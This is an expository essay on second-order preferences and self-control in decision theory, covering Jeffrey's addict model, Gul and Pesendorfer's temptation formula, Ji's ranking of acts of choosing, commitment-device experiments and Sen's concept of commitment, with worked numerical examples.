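In "Rationality and Second-Order Preferences" (2018), the philosopher Alejandro Pérez Carballo argues that Jeffrey's way of modelling the addict fails. He holds that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If so, the woman in the table is irrational, even if her numbers are consistent.

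It is not hard to see why someone might expect this. A person has to judge her possible preferences from where she stands, using the preferences she has now, and by that measure the preferences she has now look hard to beat. One argument along these lines has three premises:

1. She tends to do whatever her first-order preference favours.
2. She cares about which first-order preference she has only because of what it leads her to do.
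3. She judges the preferences she might have by her present utilities.

Suppose smoking has a utility of 4 for her and abstaining has a utility of 1, whatever she wants at the time, as the second premise requires. In the table, she smokes on 80% of the evenings when she wants to smoke and on 10% of those when she wants to abstain. Wanting to smoke then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, and wanting to abstain has an expected utility of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, so she prefers wanting to smoke. The result holds for any two utilities, as long as smoking has the higher one and wanting to smoke makes smoking more likely.

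The woman in the table violates the second premise. Smoking is worth 4 to her when she wants to smoke and 2 when she doesn't, though the act is the same. She sometimes fails to do what she wants, but her preference for wanting to abstain does not depend on a failure of the first premise. If she always did what she wanted, wanting to smoke would be worth 4 and wanting to abstain 6, so she would still prefer to want to abstain. She satisfies the third premise, since every figure comes from her present utilities.

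Any other valid argument for Pérez Carballo's conclusion must also contain an assumption that she violates, and its defender has to explain why violating it is irrational. The second premise doesn't look like a requirement of rationality. Ji's *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (2026) begins with a wife who is upset about the undone dishes. When her husband asks why she didn't just tell him to do them, she answers that he should want to. She cares about both clean dishes and what he prefers. In Ji's theory, an evaluator values a choice partly for its outcome and partly because it reveals that the chooser prefers that outcome to the available alternatives. The dishes get clean whether or not the husband could have done something else, but he reveals the preference she hopes for only if he washes them when he could be watching television. Ji states axioms for such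 an evaluator within expected utility theory. An earlier draft, *Preference over preferences*, is meant to capture guilt and pride, among other attitudes, so people can evaluate their own choices in this way too.

I think a better objection to Jeffrey's model is that it makes second-order preferences too easy to have. Suppose a contented smoker learns that her insurer pays a large bonus to customers who have no cravings. She might assign the same four utilities as the woman in the table, purely because of the money. She would prefer to want to abstain, but nobody would call her an unwilling addict. Adding cases in which the insurer pays nothing could distinguish the two women. But the same problem would arise with a woman who finds cravings uncomfortable, like a toothache, and doesn't otherwise mind being a smoker. Jeffrey's table represents the addict's preference about her preferences,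 but not what makes the craving feel alien to her.

Anyone persuaded by this, or by Pérez Carballo's conclusion, can describe the unwilling addict differently. On Watson's account, her conflict is between a judgement and a desire, so describing it doesn't require a ranking of her preferences. Or she may have more than one first-order ranking. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes a person who alternates between preferences belonging to different roles, motives or goals from a person whose single preference changes over time. Either person may or may not identify with what they find themselves preferring. If the addict alternates, one utility function could describe her as a parent at breakfast and another could describe her on the balcony at midnight, but neither would describe everything she values.

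### What a second-order preference counts for

Suppose the model is good enough, and the woman, who has a craving she wishes she didn't have, must decide whether to smoke tonight. In 1992 the philosopher Alfred Mele raised the possibility of a decision theory in which higher-order preferences override competing lower-order ones. On such a theory she ought to abstain, even though her evening would then be worth 1 instead of 4. A milder view would have her second-order preference add some weight to the option it favours. She ought then to abstain only if the added weight exceeded 3.

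In "Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality" (2011), Donald Bruckner rejects both views. He argues that second-order preferences have no bearing on acts aimed at ordinary ends and matter only when an act would help to change or maintain a first-order preference. He concludes that second-order preferences belong in the same ordering as a person's other preferences, and he thinks no separate authority is needed above that ordering.

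Over all four cases in the table, tomorrow evening is worth 3.62 to her. If a pill made sure that she wanted to abstain, the evening would be worth 5.6, so she should be willing to give up as much as 1.98 units of utility to get the pill. If a friend offered to empty her cupboard, leaving her cravings as they were, the evening would be worth only 1.5. So she should buy the pill, refuse the friend's offer, and smoke if the pill isn't available. She wishes that she didn't have the craving. Abstaining tonight while she craves a cigarette does not fulfil that wish, so it is hard to see why the wish should count in favour of abstaining.

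Two examples weaken the case for letting second-order preferences override first-order ones. Bruckner describes Kara, who has a second-order preference for preferring spending now to saving now. If second-order preferences took priority, a saver with such a preference would have to spend her money, even if the preference were only an idle wish. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagined someone who wants a Porsche and also wants not to want one. This person may conclude that his second-order desire is spoiling his fun and that he ought to get rid of it.

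Someone who thinks second-order preferences should override first-order ones could reply that only carefully considered second-order preferences should do so. Bruckner distinguishes a mere second-order preference from a fully reflective judgement about a first-order preference, and he grants that Kara's second-order preference doesn't have much force. But then the careful judgement does the overriding, as in Watson's account, and a second-order preference adds little to it.

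How lenient Bruckner's view is toward the smoker depends on whether smoking tonight maintains her craving, as it often does with habits. Suppose that abstaining tonight would lower her chance of wanting to smoke by ten percentage points on each later evening, and that she can add up utilities across evenings. Wanting to abstain gives her 2.2 more utility than wanting to smoke, so she gains an expected 0.22 on each later evening. Abstaining despite tonight's craving lowers her utility by 3. If the effect lasted for fourteen evenings, she would gain 3.08, slightly more than she lost. A single cigarette in a lifetime of abstinence might have little effect on her later cravings. But most nights affect what she will want later, so her wish not to want to smoke would give her a reason to abstain on most nights without having any special authority.

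Sometimes a person revises her ordering instead of just including her wishes in it. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) adapts a well-known theory of belief revision to show how this might work. It applies Sen's suggestion about ranking preferences to the individual comparisons that make up an ordering. Suppose the smoker prefers a cigarette to chewing gum and chewing gum to having nothing, then decides to rank having nothing above a cigarette from now on. The three comparisons form a cycle, so she has to give up one of the first two. If she is more attached to preferring gum to nothing, she drops her preference for a cigarette over gum, and her new order is gum, nothing, cigarette. Her preferences among comparisons determine which one she drops, but they don't explain why the new comparison should have priority.

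Second-order preferences might also measure how well someone's life is going, a question Bruckner deliberately sets aside. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a 2001 theory by the economist David George that bases welfare on them. If an advertiser gives someone a taste for sugary drinks, she will approve of the result by her new first-order preferences but may not by her old ones. George asks which taste she prefers to have. An objection is that her second-order preferences may change too, which starts a regress. George answers that most changes are in first-order preferences, and that second-order preferences that change can still provide a standard if they don't change along with the first-order ones. This seems right for many consumer tastes but is less convincing for a religious conversion or a long addiction, where what a person wants and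 what she wants to want may well change together.

### When the higher preference is the worse one

The psychologist Keith Stanovich doubts that the highest-order preference should take priority, because of how people actually form such preferences. The blog post *Stanovich on CEV* quotes a passage on this from his book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at.) Stanovich borrows Robert Nozick's term "rational integration" for agreement between a person's first-order and second-order preferences. A smoker who wishes they preferred not to smoke lacks it.

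Stanovich thinks a conflict between first- and second-order preferences has a practical effect that Jeffrey's example leaves out. The struggle to bring the two into line can unsettle a person's first-order preferences, so that they depend more on how the options are presented. She may then violate the axioms of utility theory. In that narrow sense, he suggests, humans are often less rational than bees. If he is right, people with such conflicts may often have no utility function, even though second-order preferences don't logically rule one out. The smoker in the table assigns 4 to smoking with a craving every time she is asked, whereas a real smoker might assign it 4 on Friday night and 1 on Saturday morning.

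One way to restore agreement between first- and second-order preferences is to evaluate the second-order preference itself. Stanovich imagines a smoker called John who prefers not to want to smoke. John may ask himself how much this wish matters to him. If he ranks it above smoking, he has ratified it, and he has more reason to join a programme for quitting or to stay out of smoky bars. If he finds that he cares more about smoking, Stanovich suspects that the wish would fade, until John wanted to smoke and didn't object to wanting to. John's preferences agree in both cases, but that agreement alone can't show which outcome is better for him.

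Jeffrey's approach could represent both versions of John. His smoking, his wanting to smoke and his wishing not to want it are all propositions, so a single ranking can compare them directly. With two possibilities for each, he would need a table of eight cases, and each further order would double the number. (Stanovich thinks that three levels above the first is about the limit for most people.)

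According to Stanovich, philosophers have tended to treat a person's highest-order preference as her true self. He prefers Otto Neurath's picture of sailors who must repair their boat at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. In the same way, no level of preference is exempt from criticism. A person can use her second-order preferences to criticise her cravings, and she can use what she enjoys to criticise her second-order preferences. The method may fail, because the preferences she relies on may be the faulty ones. Higher-order judgements can come from ideas that spread from person to person and harm the people who hold them, and nothing in Frankfurt's account prevents this.

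Having no second-order preferences against one's habits isn't a good sign in itself, either. In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), Stanovich separates the mental abilities needed to form a second-order preference from the motive to start criticising one's desires. A smoker may be able to ask whether she wants to be one but never have felt the need to, and she would look the same as someone who is content with smoking.

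### Being representable and having authority

The textbook chapter *Utility* likewise warns against confusing utility with welfare, and second-order desires make the warning more important. Suppose we define a man's welfare as the strength of his satisfied desires minus the strength of his frustrated ones. His ordinary desires come to a total of 5, but he hates himself and also has a desire of strength 10 that his welfare be below zero. If this desire is satisfied, his welfare is 15, so the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −5, so it is satisfied. The definition therefore leads to a contradiction. A function that records only how much he wants each outcome avoids this problem because it doesn't measure his welfare.

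A utility function can represent someone's wants perfectly without showing which of them should prevail. Take a man who is attracted to other men and whose church has taught him to be ashamed of it. He might assign 4 to acting on the attraction when he feels it, 1 to resisting it, 2 to acting without feeling it, and 6 to neither feeling it nor acting on it. With the same probabilities, his table would match the smoker's exactly. He would prefer to act on the attraction, but he would also prefer not to have it, and would pay up to 1.98 for a pill to remove it. Many people who would gladly help the smoker get her pill would think he needs to lose the shame instead. Experimental philosophers have found something similar in how people judge a person's true self. People tend to say that a desire someone rejects is part of who he really is if it is a desire to do something good, but not if it is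 a desire to do something bad. They seem to judge by what the desire is for, which isn't in either table.

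## Choosing one's future options: temptation and self-control

Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette or a dieter order a salad learns what each chose, but not whether the choice involved a struggle. Economists have found a way to observe that struggle by studying an earlier choice, in which people decide what options they will have later. They call any set of options a person will choose from a "menu". Nobody has to pick the extra items on a longer menu, so a person who deliberately takes a shorter one, especially if she pays for it, probably expects something on the longer menu to tempt her.

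### Lunch, seen from the morning

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning but knows that she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or she can go somewhere that serves both and resist. Their formula for the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

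Here u ranks meals as she would if she could commit to one before the craving starts, and v measures how strongly each meal tempts her at lunchtime. She then picks the meal with the highest total of u and v. The value of the menu is the u of the meal she eats minus the disutility of self-control, which is the gap in v between the most tempting meal on the menu and the one she eats.

Suppose that u(salad) = 5, u(steak) = 3 and v(salad) = 0. The value of each menu depends on how tempting the steak is:

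| Menu | Value if v(steak) = 1 | Value if v(steak) = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 5 |
| Salad and steak | 4 | 3 |
| Steak only | 3 | 3 |

If v(steak) = 1 and both meals are available, salad has a total of 5 and steak a total of 4, so she eats the salad. Her cost of self-control is 1, which leaves 4. If v(steak) = 4, steak has a total of 7 and she eats it. She has no cost of self-control, because she isn't resisting anything, but her meal is worth only 3 by u.

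She gives in once v(steak) exceeds 2, the difference in u between the two meals. Until then, every increase in temptation lowers the value of the longer menu by the same amount, but further increases don't change it.

At v(steak) = 1, someone who saw only her lunches would think she prefers salad, and at v(steak) = 4, that she prefers steak. In both cases she would rather have eaten at a restaurant without steak, but only her choice of restaurant reveals this.

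### What the choices have to look like

The numbers in the table come from preferences over gambles, as they did for von Neumann and Morgenstern. If she is indifferent in the morning between the menu with both meals and a coin toss between the other two menus, the menu with both must have a value of 4, halfway between 5 and 3. To measure v, a researcher can change the tempting item. Suppose that replacing the steak with a pie lowers the value of the menu with both meals from 4 to 3.5, and that she would still eat the salad. The pie must then be more tempting than the steak by half a unit.

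Gul and Pesendorfer prove that their formula fits a person's choices between menus if and only if those choices satisfy four axioms. Three carry over the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions from lotteries to menus. The fourth, Set Betweenness, requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. A person without temptations values a menu by its best item, so for her the combined menu is as good as A. Set Betweenness also allows the items from B to make the combined menu worse than A.

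Set Betweenness rules out some believable kinds of temptation. Suppose a dieter would enjoy her salad a little less if there were cake on the table, and less still if there were also crisps. Salad is worth 4 to her with only cake or only crisps nearby, and 3 with both. The combined menu is worse than either of the menus that make it up, which violates Set Betweenness. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula it would be worth 4, because only the most tempting item counts. They mention this possibility, along with temptation that varies at random, but set both aside to stay close to the standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the axiom is too restrictive as an account of temptation.

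An older approach, dating back to Robert Strotz in 1955, treats the dieter's preferences as changing between morning and lunchtime. In the morning she tries to limit what she can choose at noon. If she is sure that she will eat the salad anyway, she has no reason to avoid having steak on the menu. For Gul and Pesendorfer she does have a reason, because resisting the steak is unpleasant.

The two approaches also differ about whether taking the steak away makes her better off. If she would otherwise eat it, Strotz's account gives no clear answer, because removing it helps her morning self but hurts her lunchtime self. For Gul and Pesendorfer, she is unambiguously better off. They get this result by assuming that her preferences don't change, so even as she starts eating the steak she would agree that the vegetarian restaurant was the better choice. That is true of some dieters, though Strotz's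 account better fits a diner who thinks at noon that she was being silly in the morning.

### One function with two rankings inside it

A single utility function, U, represents all the dieter's preferences among menus, and in that sense one function can describe a person in conflict with herself. No function that ranks only meals could replace it. When v(steak) = 1, she eats the salad whether or not steak is available. A function of meals alone would therefore assign both lunches the same number, although she prefers one to the other.

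The function U also contains two rankings of the same meals, with the salad higher in u and the steak higher in v. The model predicts that she will eat the meal with the higher sum of u and v, and which meal that is depends on how strong the temptation is. So the existence of U does not settle which meal she values more.

The functions u and v both compare meals rather than preferences, so u is not a second-order preference, even though it belongs to her calmer moments and v looks like a craving. The formula comes closest to a preference about preferences in implying that she would be better off if steak tempted her less. If v(steak) fell from 1 to 0, the menu with both meals would be worth 5 instead of 4, so she would sacrifice up to one unit of utility for a pill that had this effect. She might want the pill only because resisting is uncomfortable, in which case she is more like someone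 who wants a toothache gone than like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

Menu choices can also miss a second-order preference that a person has. The smoker who would pay to lose her craving had good reason to refuse a friend's offer to empty her cupboard. A researcher who saw her choose the full cupboard over the empty one would wrongly conclude that cigarettes do not tempt her. Gul and Pesendorfer's test finds conflicts that a person can escape by removing an option, but some of the worst conflicts cannot be escaped that way.

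The axioms also don't imply that following u is wiser than following the other ranking. A man who works too much might rent a desk an hour from home so that he won't be tempted to leave work for his family's Saturday lunch. His choice of menu shows that u ranks work above lunch. The formula therefore treats his family as a temptation, and he may agree, but most of his friends would not.

The formula can also fit a case in which v is the person's conscience. Suppose a woman would rather keep her money than give it to charity, and she crosses the road to avoid a collector because she would feel guilty about refusing. Let u(keep) = 5, u(give) = 3, v(keep) = 0 and v(give) = 1, the same numbers as the dieter's. Avoiding the collector is worth 5, meeting him and refusing is worth 4, and having to give is worth 3. Here u is self-interest, v is what she thinks she ought to prefer, and the cost of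 1 is guilt. Ji (2025) interprets Gul and Pesendorfer's formula in a similar way in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, calling u the first-order preference and treating the rest of the formula as the second-order part. Because the choices fit either interpretation, a researcher needs other evidence to know whether a person is avoiding a temptation or a duty.

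### Ranking acts of choosing

Ji makes the second-order preference the starting point. Instead of ranking meals or menus, an evaluator ranks acts of choosing. An act of choosing is a pair (x, A), which means picking x when everything else in A was available. The evaluator may be someone else, such as a parent, or the chooser herself. In the basic model she doesn't care about outcomes at all, only about what the choice reveals:

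V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

In this formula v is the ranking that the evaluator thinks the chooser ideally ought to have, so it plays a different role from the v that tempted the dieter. The reference option, r(A), is the one whose selection from A is worth exactly as much to the evaluator as no choice at all. Ji illustrates it with a child whose parents ask which of them he likes better. If he tosses a coin, neither parent is pleased or hurt, just as if he had never had a say. The coin toss is then the reference option, and preferring one parent outright counts as a gain or a loss relative to it. (For this reason the basic model assumes that people can randomise among the items on a menu.)

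Ji's key axiom, Relativity, guarantees that a reference option exists. For any two menus A and B, there must be some x in A and some y in B such that choosing x from A is exactly as good as choosing y from B. The idea is that a person can choose badly from a good menu and well from a bad one. Suppose an investor wants a business partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when he could have had $30. The second ended up with more, but the first made the choice the investor was looking for. If the axiom failed, every choice from some menu would be better than every choice from another, and the evaluator would be judging what the menus contained instead of what the chooser preferred. The axiom also implies that choices from one-item menus are all equally good, with a value of zero, because they give no evidence of what the chooser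 prefers.

Different evaluators can have different reference options. Suppose a parent assigns 10 to doing homework, 2 to playing outside and 0 to watching television, and the child plays outside when all three are available. A parent whose reference is the best option gives this choice 2 − 10 = −8, an attitude Ji calls purely paternalistic. A parent whose reference is the worst option gives it 2 − 0 = 2, which Ji calls purely libertarian. Under the first attitude, a choice can bring guilt but never pride, and under the second, the reverse. A parent whose reference is halfway between the best and worst values gives the choice −3, but would give it 1 if homework were not available.

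Most people feel proud of hard choices and not of obvious ones, which no fixed rule of this kind captures. Ji therefore also considers a reference that depends on how far the ideal preference conflicts with the one the evaluator expects the chooser to have. If t represents the expected preference, the value of the reference is

v(r(A)) = max over y in A of [v(y) + t(y)] − max over z in A of t(z)

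This is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula again, with v as the ideal and t as the temptation. Ji shows a surprising consequence of it with a person who divides money between herself and a stranger. She expects to be selfish, so t is the amount she keeps, but she would like to be generous, so v is the amount the stranger gets. She can choose a fair split, with $5 each, or a selfish one, with $6 for her and $4 for the stranger. The highest total of v and t is 10 and the highest t is 6, so the reference is worth 10 − 6 = 4. Choosing the fair split is worth 5 − 4 = 1.

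If a third option gives each of them $7, the highest total becomes 14 and the highest t becomes 7, so the reference is worth 7. Taking the new option is worth 7 − 7 = 0. It is the best outcome for both people, but choosing it requires her to sacrifice neither fairness nor money, so it gives her nothing to be proud of. She could make a choice worth more if this option were not available.

If she also cares about outcomes, what she does depends on how much. Suppose each dollar she keeps is worth 0.4 to her. The fair split from the short menu is worth 0.4 × 5 + 1 = 3 in total, and the new option from the long menu is worth 0.4 × 7 + 0 = 2.8, so she would remove the new option if she could. At 0.6 per dollar, the totals are 4 and 4.2, and she would keep it. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory can explain why someone removes an option she would otherwise have chosen, but only if the option is a temptation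 she thinks is worse than another option, so it can't explain why she would remove the $7 option, which isn't worse by anyone's standard.

Her pride is odd, since removing the option costs the stranger $2. Ji recognises that if she judges her choice of menu as well as her choice from it, she may feel responsible for the money that both of them lost and keep the longer menu. Ji suggests experiments to look for the effect, including one in which a recipient sees what each candidate did in an earlier game and then chooses who will divide the money. For now, the example shows that such a preference would be coherent, but it doesn't show that anyone has it.

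Ji's V is better described as a second-order preference than Gul and Pesendorfer's u, because V evaluates a choice by the preference that the choice reveals. But V evaluates only what shows up in choices. Ji distinguishes three complaints the wife might have about the undone dishes: the dishes are still dirty, her husband chose not to wash them, or he would dislike washing them even if he did it willingly. The model represents the second complaint but not the third. Similarly, a smoker who turns down a cigarette she craves has made the ideal choice, and her craving does not lower V. V comes close to Frankfurt's second-order volition, but it does not capture a wish to be rid of the craving.

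In the 2025 paper, Ji adds outcomes only in a late section, by giving each choice a value of u(x) + V(x, A). In the 2026 version, according to its abstract, Ji includes them from the start, and the axioms separately identify the evaluator's preference over outcomes and her second-order preference. Temptation and self-control are a special case, in which she may have to trade off the best outcome against the best choice. This makes the theory easier to apply to real people, who nearly always care about what they get.

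### A laboratory test with a secret story

If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, some people should prefer a shorter menu even though they expect to resist the temptation on the longer one. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) looked for such people among 120 subjects at New York University. The subjects wrote down strange things that had happened to them, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The experimenter then opened the envelope containing the story in front of everyone and acted surprised. For the next 45 minutes, each subject had to watch a number that changed every second and type in the latest one at each of five prompts. Each correct answer earned $2, but anyone who read the story would be paid for only four prompts.

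Before the task, subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access with the lower pay, and a choice between the two during the task. Half the time, a subject received the choice regardless of her ranking. Otherwise, a lottery assigned the menu, with better odds for those she had ranked higher. This procedure gave subjects a reason to rank the menus honestly and let Toussaert see what people did when they faced a choice they had hoped to avoid.

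| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of subjects | Natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No story, choice, story | 35.8% | Tempted, but expects to resist |
| Choice ranked first on its own | 34.2% | Wants to keep her options open |
| No story tied with choice, then story | 9.2% | Not tempted |
| No story, story, choice | 6.7% | Would feel guilty about giving in |
| No story, then choice tied with story | 2.5% | Tempted, and expects to give in |
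| Any other | 11.7% | |

If subjects had ranked the menus at random, each possible ranking would have had a share of about 7.7%. The self-control ranking had more than four times that share. The ranking that Strotz's approach predicts for people who want to restrict themselves was less common than it would have been by chance.

A person might also rank having the choice in the middle because she is unsure whether she will give in, rather than because resisting takes effort. Toussaert therefore asked subjects what they expected to do. Almost all those with the self-control ranking expected to resist, and only one of those who then faced the choice read the story, compared with more than 20% of the other subjects. Subjects also performed worse at the task when the story was available, which suggests that resisting it took some effort.

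The preference was not strong. Of the 43 subjects with the self-control ranking, 25 would give up money or work extra minutes to have no access to a stranger's anecdote rather than a choice, and the average for all 43 was 14 cents. Toussaert's more cautious estimate of the share of self-control types is 23%. An anecdote is also a much weaker temptation than a cigarette, so people who can resist it may still give in to a cigarette.

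The results support Gul and Pesendorfer's idea that unchosen options can be a burden, but 49 of the 120 subjects violated Set Betweenness, either by ranking having the choice first or by ranking it last, apparently out of guilt. A theory of how people choose menus has to allow for curiosity and uncertainty as well as temptation.

If resisting temptation takes effort, records of what people consume will not show all the harm that temptations do. Toussaert gives the example of a ban on smoking in public places. The ban could help even former smokers who would not have relapsed without it, because they would no longer have to resist the cigarettes around them. A cigarette tax would not help them if they weren't buying any.

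### Paying to tie one's own hands

Outside the laboratory, economists study commitment devices, which people use to restrict or penalise their own later choices. In the best-known experiment, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a Philippine bank to offer a savings account that locked clients' money until a date or balance they had chosen. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered the account to 710 of them at random; 202 (28.4%) opened one. Women were more likely to accept if their answers to hypothetical questions showed more impatience about the present than about the future. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group.

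A client who opens a locked savings account chooses a shorter menu, since she could have saved the same money in an ordinary account and kept the option of spending it. Self-control is one reason to do this, but a locked account also protects her savings from her family. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* describes a follow-up in which the offer of an account raised an index of women's power over household decisions by 0.14 to 0.25 standard deviations, and it suggests that part of the appeal was sole control of the account. A woman who opens one to keep money from her husband may therefore have no inner conflict about spending it.

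People often want commitment only when it is free. Toussaert cites an experiment by Ned Augenblick and colleagues in which 59% of subjects wanted it when it was free and almost nobody wanted it when it cost 25 cents. *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Mark Dean, adds that behavioural economists invented most of the formal commitment devices in use, and that there is arguably little evidence of everyday demand for them. Resolutions and gym memberships are more common, but people have other reasons for those.

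Some of the demand for commitment that experimenters find may not be real. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered people contracts that committed them to visiting a gym more often, and also contracts that committed them to visiting less often. Many of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. It is hard to think of a self-control problem that would call for both. These people may have misunderstood the offer, or felt they ought to say yes to whatever an experimenter proposed. A researcher who treats every accepted contract as a sign of temptation could therefore attribute inner conflict to people who have none.

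People who want a commitment device can still choose the wrong one. In a later Philippine experiment, described in *When Commitment Fails*, clients agreed to save in fixed instalments and set their own penalty for defaulting. Savings rose sharply on average, but more than half of those who opened the account defaulted. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory assumes that people correctly predict what they will do, but the clients who defaulted had misjudged how large a penalty they needed to keep saving. They paid the penalty and did not complete the plan.

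## Commitment: acting against one's own welfare or one's own goals

Amartya Sen uses "commitment" to mean acting for others or for a rule in a way that one's own welfare does not explain. A saver who locks up her money so that she can't spend it usually isn't showing commitment in this sense, because she is looking after herself. The worker who joined a strike that would have succeeded without him seems to be. Unlike the smoker, he may have no wish to be different, so any difficulty in describing him with one utility function must have another source.

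### One ordering for three purposes

In "Rational Fools", Sen begins with Francis Edgeworth's 1881 claim that self-interest alone moves every agent in economics. Edgeworth considered most of the people around him impure egoists, but he thought the claim was near enough to the truth in war and commercial contracts. He argued that people in those settings plainly do not act for the good of all. Sen objects that people also act for groups larger than themselves but smaller than everyone, such as their families, friends, neighbours and social classes. A striker, for example, acts for a few hundred workmates. Showing that people are not utilitarians therefore does not show that they are egoists.

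Economists can also arrive at egoism by definition. If they define a person's preferences by his choices, as Samuelson proposed, and then equate his utility with his interest, anyone who chooses consistently counts as serving his own interests, whether he is, in Sen's words, "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious militant". Joseph Butler attacked a similar argument in his sermons in the 1720s.

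Sen grants that the theory has some content, because inconsistent choices would refute it. But it is hard to test. If a man works through one strike and joins the next, he may be inconsistent or he may have changed his mind. Sen guesses that a poll of economists would find some who think the theory can't be falsified, some who think it can be but hasn't been, and some who think it is obviously false.

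The definition is harmful when used to assess welfare. Suppose the strike costs the worker £400. If whatever he chooses is best for him, he must have gained something worth more than £400 to him by striking. A union officer who reasoned this way would see no point in a hardship fund, because the definition implies that none of the strikers is worse off overall.

According to Sen, the approach presumes too little, because choices are not our only evidence about a person, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise between welfare and other considerations. If we asked the worker why he went on strike, he might say that he would have been better off at work but that striking was right. Here he acts on his moral opinion, but in the eighth week of a strike, with the rent due, he might put his welfare first and return to work. No single ordering can then describe his choices, his welfare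 and his moral opinion, which is partly why Sen proposed the meta-ranking.

### Sympathy and commitment

When concern for others takes the form of sympathy, a person's choices can still serve her own welfare. The philosopher Ann Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, quotes Sen's definition of sympathy as "the case in which concern for others directly affects one's own welfare". Sen's example is hearing that other people are being tortured. It is sympathy if the news makes someone feel sick, and commitment if she feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it.

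Sen thinks that acting from sympathy is in an important sense egoistic, since helping others also relieves the helper's own distress or adds to her pleasure. This description can mislead, because a man who is upset by his friend's pain may want to end the friend's pain, not his own, and would find a sedative a strange solution. Mark Peacock distinguishes contemplative from active sympathy and treats the contemplative kind as more basic. He also argues that altruism can go with either sympathy or commitment, depending on how one defines altruism. So knowing that someone acted for others isn't enough to tell whether he acted from sympathy or commitment.

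Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. Boy A invites boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. A complains that this is unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken if he had chosen first, and A says the small one. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

B's argument works if sympathy would have led A to take the small apple. Suppose each boy gets 3 units of enjoyment from the large apple and 1 from the small one, and A's welfare is his own enjoyment plus s times B's. A's welfare is then 1 + 3s if he has the small apple and 3 + s if he has the large one. He is better off with the small apple only if s is greater than 1, meaning that B's enjoyment matters more to his welfare than his own does. At s = 1.5, the small apple gives him 5.5 and the large one 4.5, so he should be pleased with B's choice.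 At s = 0.5, the small apple gives him 2.5 and the large one 3.5. B's choice then leaves him 1 unit worse off, and if he would still have taken the small apple himself, sympathy doesn't explain it. Sen infers from A's anger that A was probably acting on commitment.

The inference isn't conclusive, because A might have enjoyed being generous, in which case B deprived him of a pleasure by grabbing the apple first. In *Introduction*, the opening of a book on Sen's concepts, Peacock remarks that the example leaves much unclear, and a later chapter by Peacock discusses the economist Geoffrey Brennan's doubt that it shows what commitment is. Peacock also sets out an interpretation on which A follows a norm. Suppose the norm is that whoever chooses first should leave the larger apple. It would require either boy to take the small apple if he went first. A's anger is then consistent with his hypothetical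 choice, since he would have kept the rule and B broke it. The boys end up with the same apples as if A had chosen first, but A objects to how it happened.

Sen first defines commitment as choosing an act that one expects to leave one worse off, then widens the definition because a committed act may also happen to be best for the person. Suppose striking is best for the worker because his mates would shun him for months if he crossed the picket line. He may still be acting on commitment. Sen's test is whether he would still strike in some circumstances where striking was no longer best for him, for example if nobody could ever find out who had worked. Someone who strikes only to avoid being shunned would then go in to work.

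This makes commitment hard to observe. The blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen as saying that evidence of commitment can't come only from watching people's choices and must include "introspection and discussion". The fact that the worker struck does not reveal his motive, so his own account is needed even though it may be flattering or mistaken.

Cudd lists some of the conduct Sen has in mind, including voting, telling the truth when lying would be to one's advantage, contributing to public goods, and taking care over one's work when nobody is checking. Commitment is not always admirable. Loyalty to a group can mix selfish and selfless motives, since the striker's union is also raising his own pay. The group's cause may also be bad. Cudd adds that some commitments are suspect because of what they do to the person who has them, as when oppressed people come to believe they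 deserve to be treated as second-class citizens and act accordingly.

### What "self-interested" can mean

In "Goals, Commitment, and Identity" (1985), and again in *Rationality and Freedom* (2002), Sen separates three assumptions that economists often run together when they describe people as self-interested:

- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and the other features of her own life.
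- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximise her own welfare, or its expected value when she is uncertain.
- Self-goal choice: her choices are guided only by her own goals, whatever those are.

They concern what makes a person's life go well, what she aims at, and what determines her acts. We can give up any one of them and keep the other two. We can see this by giving the worker three different reasons for striking. Suppose his wages and leisure would give him a welfare of 10 if he worked and 6 if he struck.

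| The worker | Welfare if he works | Welfare if he strikes | His goals, if he works | His goals, if he strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Fair-minded | 10 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Loyal | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The sympathetic worker would be miserable at his bench while his friends stood outside in the rain. This would lower his welfare by 5 units, so striking is better for him. His welfare is not self-centred, because it depends on how things go for them. But he aims only at his own welfare and acts on that aim.

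The fair-minded worker would sleep well after a day at work. He also has the goal of doing his share of anything he benefits from, and he gives this goal a weight of 5. Striking therefore scores 6 + 5 = 11 by his goals, even though it lowers his welfare to 6. His welfare is self-centred and he pursues only his own goals, but his welfare is not his only goal.

The loyal worker isn't distressed by the others' situation, and his only goal is his own welfare. Working would serve that goal better than striking, but he strikes because the union voted to. If such a person is possible, he violates only self-goal choice, the assumption that a person's choices are guided by his own goals.

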